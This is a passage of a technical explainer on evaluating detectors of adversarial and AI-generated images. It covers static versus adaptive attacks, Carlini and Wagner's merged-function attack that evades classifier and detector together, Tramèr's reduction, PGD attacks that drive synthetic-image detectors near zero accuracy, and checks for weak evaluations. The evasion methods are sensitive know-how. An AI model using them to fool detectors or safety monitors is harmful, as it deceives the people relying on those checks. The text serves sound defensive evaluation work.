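Here c(x′) is 1 if the classifier still labels the altered image x′ correctly or the detector flags it, and 0 otherwise. A static attack tries one altered version of each image, and a second static attack adds one more. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by at most 8/255, it can take up to 17 values, so there are up to 17³⁰⁷² versions. Rerunning a static attack only measures the same upper bound more precisely.

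VoteAlign's detection rate of 99.97% was measured on five attacks that all ignored the detector, so it doesn't show how well VoteAlign catches attackers who adapt to it. Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to "the tested classifier-targeted attacks". An attacker with the detector's parameters could compute gradients through its three scoring models and its support vector machine, and lower their scores while changing CLIP's label. VoteAlign raises an alarm only if both the average score and the support vector machine indicate an attack, so the attacker has to beat only one of them.

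### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors of altered images against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method, and can train a copy to practise on. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all the detector's parameters.

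Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, who doesn't know a detector is in use. With perfect knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner beat all ten. Five of the detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector, by Gong and colleagues, was a second network trained to separate attacked images from normal ones. It caught 98% of new static attacks on handwritten digits. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "attacked":

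G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for each of the N ordinary classes

G(x)_(N+1) = (Z_D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F stands for the classifier's raw scores and Z_D for the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose an altered photograph of a dog scores 10 for wolf and 9 for dog, and the detector's score is 0.5. The extra class scores 15, so the merged function G outputs "attacked". If further changes lower the detector's score to −0.2, the extra class scores 8 and G outputs "wolf". An ordinary attack that makes G output "wolf" has therefore fooled both networks. This worked every time against Gong's detector, with changes only about a tenth larger than those needed to fool the unprotected classifier.

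Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice of function often made a detector look much more robust than it was, so an adaptive attack can also fail because it is poorly designed.

Later detectors fared little better. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a stronger attack broke Feature Squeezing in 2018. Wan and Yang still use Feature Squeezing as a baseline in their comparison, as do Kaul and colleagues in theirs. Defences for language models have the same problem. When researchers re-tested twelve of them in October 2025, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most had shown near-zero attack success.

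### Is detection easier than classification?

Researchers turned to detection partly because it seemed easier than building a classifier that labels attacked images correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely related.

His proof concerns a classifier paired with a detector. The pair is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either flags or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr turns such a pair into a classifier that always gives an answer and is robust up to ε/2. Given an altered image x̂ at most ε/2 from x, the new classifier works like this:

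1. If the detector accepts x̂, output the label that the pair gives it.
2. If the detector flags x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The pair correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the answer is right.

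The halved distance allows a comparison between detectors and ordinary classifiers. If a detector and classifier pair is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, a classifier exists that is robust on 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that distance. He applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

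Step 2 of the proof requires a search that is intractable when the detector is a neural network, so the new classifier exists in theory but nobody could use it. A detector might be robust even though nobody can build an equally robust practical classifier. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. He offers the result as a check on whether a claim is plausible, and it doesn't refute any particular detector.

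The check applies only to claims about every alteration within ε. VoteAlign's 99.97% is a static rate, which is not such a claim, so we can't infer anything about classifiers from it.

### Synthetic-image detectors under attack

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two labels, so an attacker can use ordinary image attacks on it directly. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested seven such detectors in *RAID*, a benchmark unrelated to the text collection of the same name. Their images came from 4,800 real photographs and four image generators. On unaltered images, the detectors had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.99.

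The researchers then ran ten steps of PGD against each detector, with full access to it and a limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel. The AUROC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. They altered both the real photographs and the generated images. An AUROC of zero means that every generated image scored below every real one.

The results for two of the detectors show how much depends on which model the attacker can use:

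| Model used to make the attack | AUROC of a detector built on CLIP | AUROC of a detector built on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Another CLIP-based detector | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| A detector similar to the ResNet-50 one | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| All six other detectors together | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| The detector itself | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A tester who tried only the first attack would conclude that the ResNet-50 detector was robust. The third row shows that an attacker with no access to the target detector can greatly reduce its performance by attacking several other detectors at once.

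For the public benchmark, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked all seven detectors together and saved the images so that others could test new detectors on them. At 16/255, these images lowered the AUROC of two independently built detectors, DDA from 0.93 to 0.34 and AIDE from 0.78 to 0.60. AIDE's weaknesses may simply differ from those of the seven, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it is more robust than DDA against an attacker who targets it. The researchers describe the benchmark as a necessary but not sufficient test of robustness, because a detector that passes might still fail against an attack designed for it.

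Changes of 16/255 can be visible. Images altered at that level averaged 0.63 on a standard measure of structural similarity to their originals, where 1 means identical. At 8/255, the average was 0.85.

*Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) used this smaller limit against six detectors, with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. After a PGD attack, no detector had an accuracy above 1.75%. However, five of the six were no better than guessing before the attack, with accuracies between 37% and 52%, and one detector had caught only one of the 1,000 generated images.

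The sixth detector, D3, had worked reasonably well, with an accuracy of 83.9%. The counts of correct answers give its TPR and FPR:

| D3 | TPR on generated images | FPR on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 73.6% | 5.8% |
| After the attack | 2.4% | 98.9% |

A forger needs only the attack in the first column, altering generated images so that they are accepted as real. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can use the attack in the second column.

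A follow-up, *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), tested twenty detectors on images from ten generators released between 2022 and 2026. All twenty fell below 2% accuracy at the same pixel limit.

### When developers attack their own detector

Kaul and colleagues did run adaptive attacks on their tampering detector, which looks for a mismatch between the classifier's representation of an image and one made by rounding pixel values to primes. Their attacker knows the whole design except the secret bits that control the rounding, and tries to maximise

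classifier's error on x − λ × average of C(x, x₀; b) over possible secret bits b

Here x₀ is the original image and C measures how far the altered image is from it in the two representations. The weight λ sets the importance of staying close to the original relative to fooling the classifier. A second version of the attack doubles the weight on the classifier's representation.

Kaul and colleagues report detection of 84% to 90% under these attacks on three image collections. These figures appear to be accuracies. If half the test images were clean and the FPR was still about 1.6%, the TPR was only about 70% to 82%.

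A better attack would probably lower the detection rate further. The penalty C works against the attack, because the classifier bases its label on the same representation the attacker is trying to preserve. The detector also doesn't measure C, because it never sees the original image. An attacker could let both representations move a long way, as long as they moved in similar ways. Gaussian blur, the static attack the detector handled worst, seems to do this by accident.

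The rounding may also have hindered the attack. PGD works by following the gradient, but rounding turns a smooth input into steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but Kaul and colleagues don't mention doing this. They also don't give the pixel limit, the number of steps or λ for these attacks. Without the pixel limit, a reader can't apply Tramèr's check.

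The secret bits may give some protection, as a password does. To find out how much, the developers could repeat the attack with an attacker who knows the bits. A much lower detection rate would show that the original rate depends on keeping the bits secret.

When developers test their own detector with an adaptive attack, a success proves that the detector has a weakness, but a failure could mean either that the detector is robust or that the attack was poor. Although developers know their detector best, they have a reason to stop looking for weaknesses once an attack has failed. They can make a high detection rate more credible by publishing the attack code, inviting outsiders to improve it, and showing that the attack can find weaknesses where they exist.

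### Telling a strong detector from a failed attack

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test for this last point. Their binarization test plants a weakness in the system and checks whether the attack finds it. For a classifier with a detector, it works like this:

1. Take a clean image and make many slightly altered versions of it, well within the pixel limit.
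2. Make one or more versions at the limit itself, keeping only versions that the detector accepts.
3. Replace the classifier's last layer with a new one, trained on the network's existing features to separate the first group from the second. Each version at the limit now gets a different label from the clean image and passes the detector, so a successful attack certainly exists.
4. Run the attack on the modified system, and repeat the procedure for other images.

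The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They also test random changes, with about as many tries as the attack had. If the random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find.

An attack that doesn't account for the detector could still pass the first test if the detector rarely flags anything near the image. A second, inverted test therefore reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack has to find an altered image that the detector would normally flag. An attack that doesn't account for the detector may pass one test but is unlikely to pass both.

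Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them detectors, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Yang and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy under attack for one of the detectors. The attack they used targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also made the altered image's internal features resemble those of a normal image. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced the accuracy to below 12%.

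Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack tried to change the classifier's predicted label even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Failing means only that the attack can't show the defence to be strong, not that the defence is weak.

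A simpler check is to plot the detection rate against attack effort. With no limit on pixel changes, an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with a normal photograph of a wolf, and the detector would flag it only at its false-positive rate. So if detection stays high as the limit grows very large, the attack isn't working.

Giving an adaptive attack more steps shouldn't help the detector, because an attack that keeps the best version it has found can't do worse by running longer. Most of the detectors in Wan and Yang's comparison did better against the longer PGD attack, but that attack was static and aimed only at CLIP.

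Comparing an attack with simpler ones can reveal other faults. Eddoubi and colleagues added random noise within the same pixel limits and found that it reduced AUROC by 10% to 16% of its original value. Their attack on six detectors reduced the AUROC of the seventh by 65% to 87% on average, so the damage came from the attack and not from a general loss of image quality. An attack with full access to the detector should also do at least as well as one without, because the attacker can ignore the extra information. If it does worse, its gradients are probably misleading.

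The attack software needs checking too, because Cinà and colleagues found that two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, the attack code for one classifier had left part of the network in training mode, so the network behaved differently during the attack. The attack found the planted weakness on only 4% of images. Correcting the code and running more steps raised this to 100%, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to about 1%.

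### What static rates can still tell an operator

Many people who try to evade a detector don't study it first. A student may run an essay through whatever paraphrasing tool comes up in a search, and a spammer may use a program written to beat some other filter. A static rate measured on the tools these attackers use is the right one for them, since an adaptive rate would be too pessimistic. An operator who expects both kinds of attacker can average the two rates, weighted by how common each kind is.

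A detector that catches 97% of static attacks and 10% of adaptive ones catches about 93% of all attacks when one in twenty is adaptive, and 53.5% when half are. The share of adaptive attacks can rise quickly. Designing an attack may take an expert weeks, but once someone publishes it as a program, anyone can run it. Eddoubi and colleagues' results also show that attackers don't need to know which detector they face if their tool works against several.

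In their follow-up study, Hashmi and colleagues use one threshold for users who don't try to evade the method and another for users who do. The method tries to reproduce an image with known generators and certifies the image as authentic only if none of them can do so closely. Each image gets a score, which is higher when reproduction fails. For the generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a threshold of 0.0365 keeps wrong certifications to at most 1% of generated images when nobody is trying to evade the method. When the researchers altered the generated images to raise their scores, they had to increase the threshold to 0.038 to keep the same limit. They warn that a stronger search or a new kind of attack could push scores above the second threshold too, and an operator would then have to reset it.

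### What a certified bound adds

Attacks can only set an upper limit on the worst-case rate. A certified bound sets a lower limit, using a mathematical proof that no alteration of a given image within a stated distance can get past the detector. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, proves that 400 are safe, and finds attacks that get 450 others through. The worst-case rate is then between 40% and 55%, and a better proof or a better attack could narrow the range.

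Tramèr shows how to turn certified classifiers into detectors. The detector accepts an image only if it can prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it, and flags the image otherwise. Suppose the classifier is robust up to ε/2 around an original image x, and an attacker makes a version x̂ at distance ε that the classifier labels wrongly. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this image correctly because it is within ε/2 of x. The detector could accept x̂ only if the classifier gave the halfway image the same wrong label as x̂, so it flags x̂.

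The drawback is a high false-positive rate, because the detector also flags every clean image for which the proof fails. If the classifier is certifiably robust on 60% of clean images, the detector flags the other 40%. Tramèr found that the best detector with a proven guarantee on CIFAR-10 had an error rate within 3% of what this construction would give.

Most certificates cover only small pixel changes, not blur or paraphrasing. The number of images a verifier can certify may also vary greatly with the training seed.

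The words "provable" and "certified" don't always refer to a bound of this kind. Kaul and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images differ by some margin in the quantity their detector measures. The proof relies on assumptions about how the classifier responds to small changes, and the margin can be zero, so the proof doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. Hashmi and colleagues' method issues certificates based on a threshold set with a sample of attacked images, which limits errors under those attacks but not under every possible alteration.
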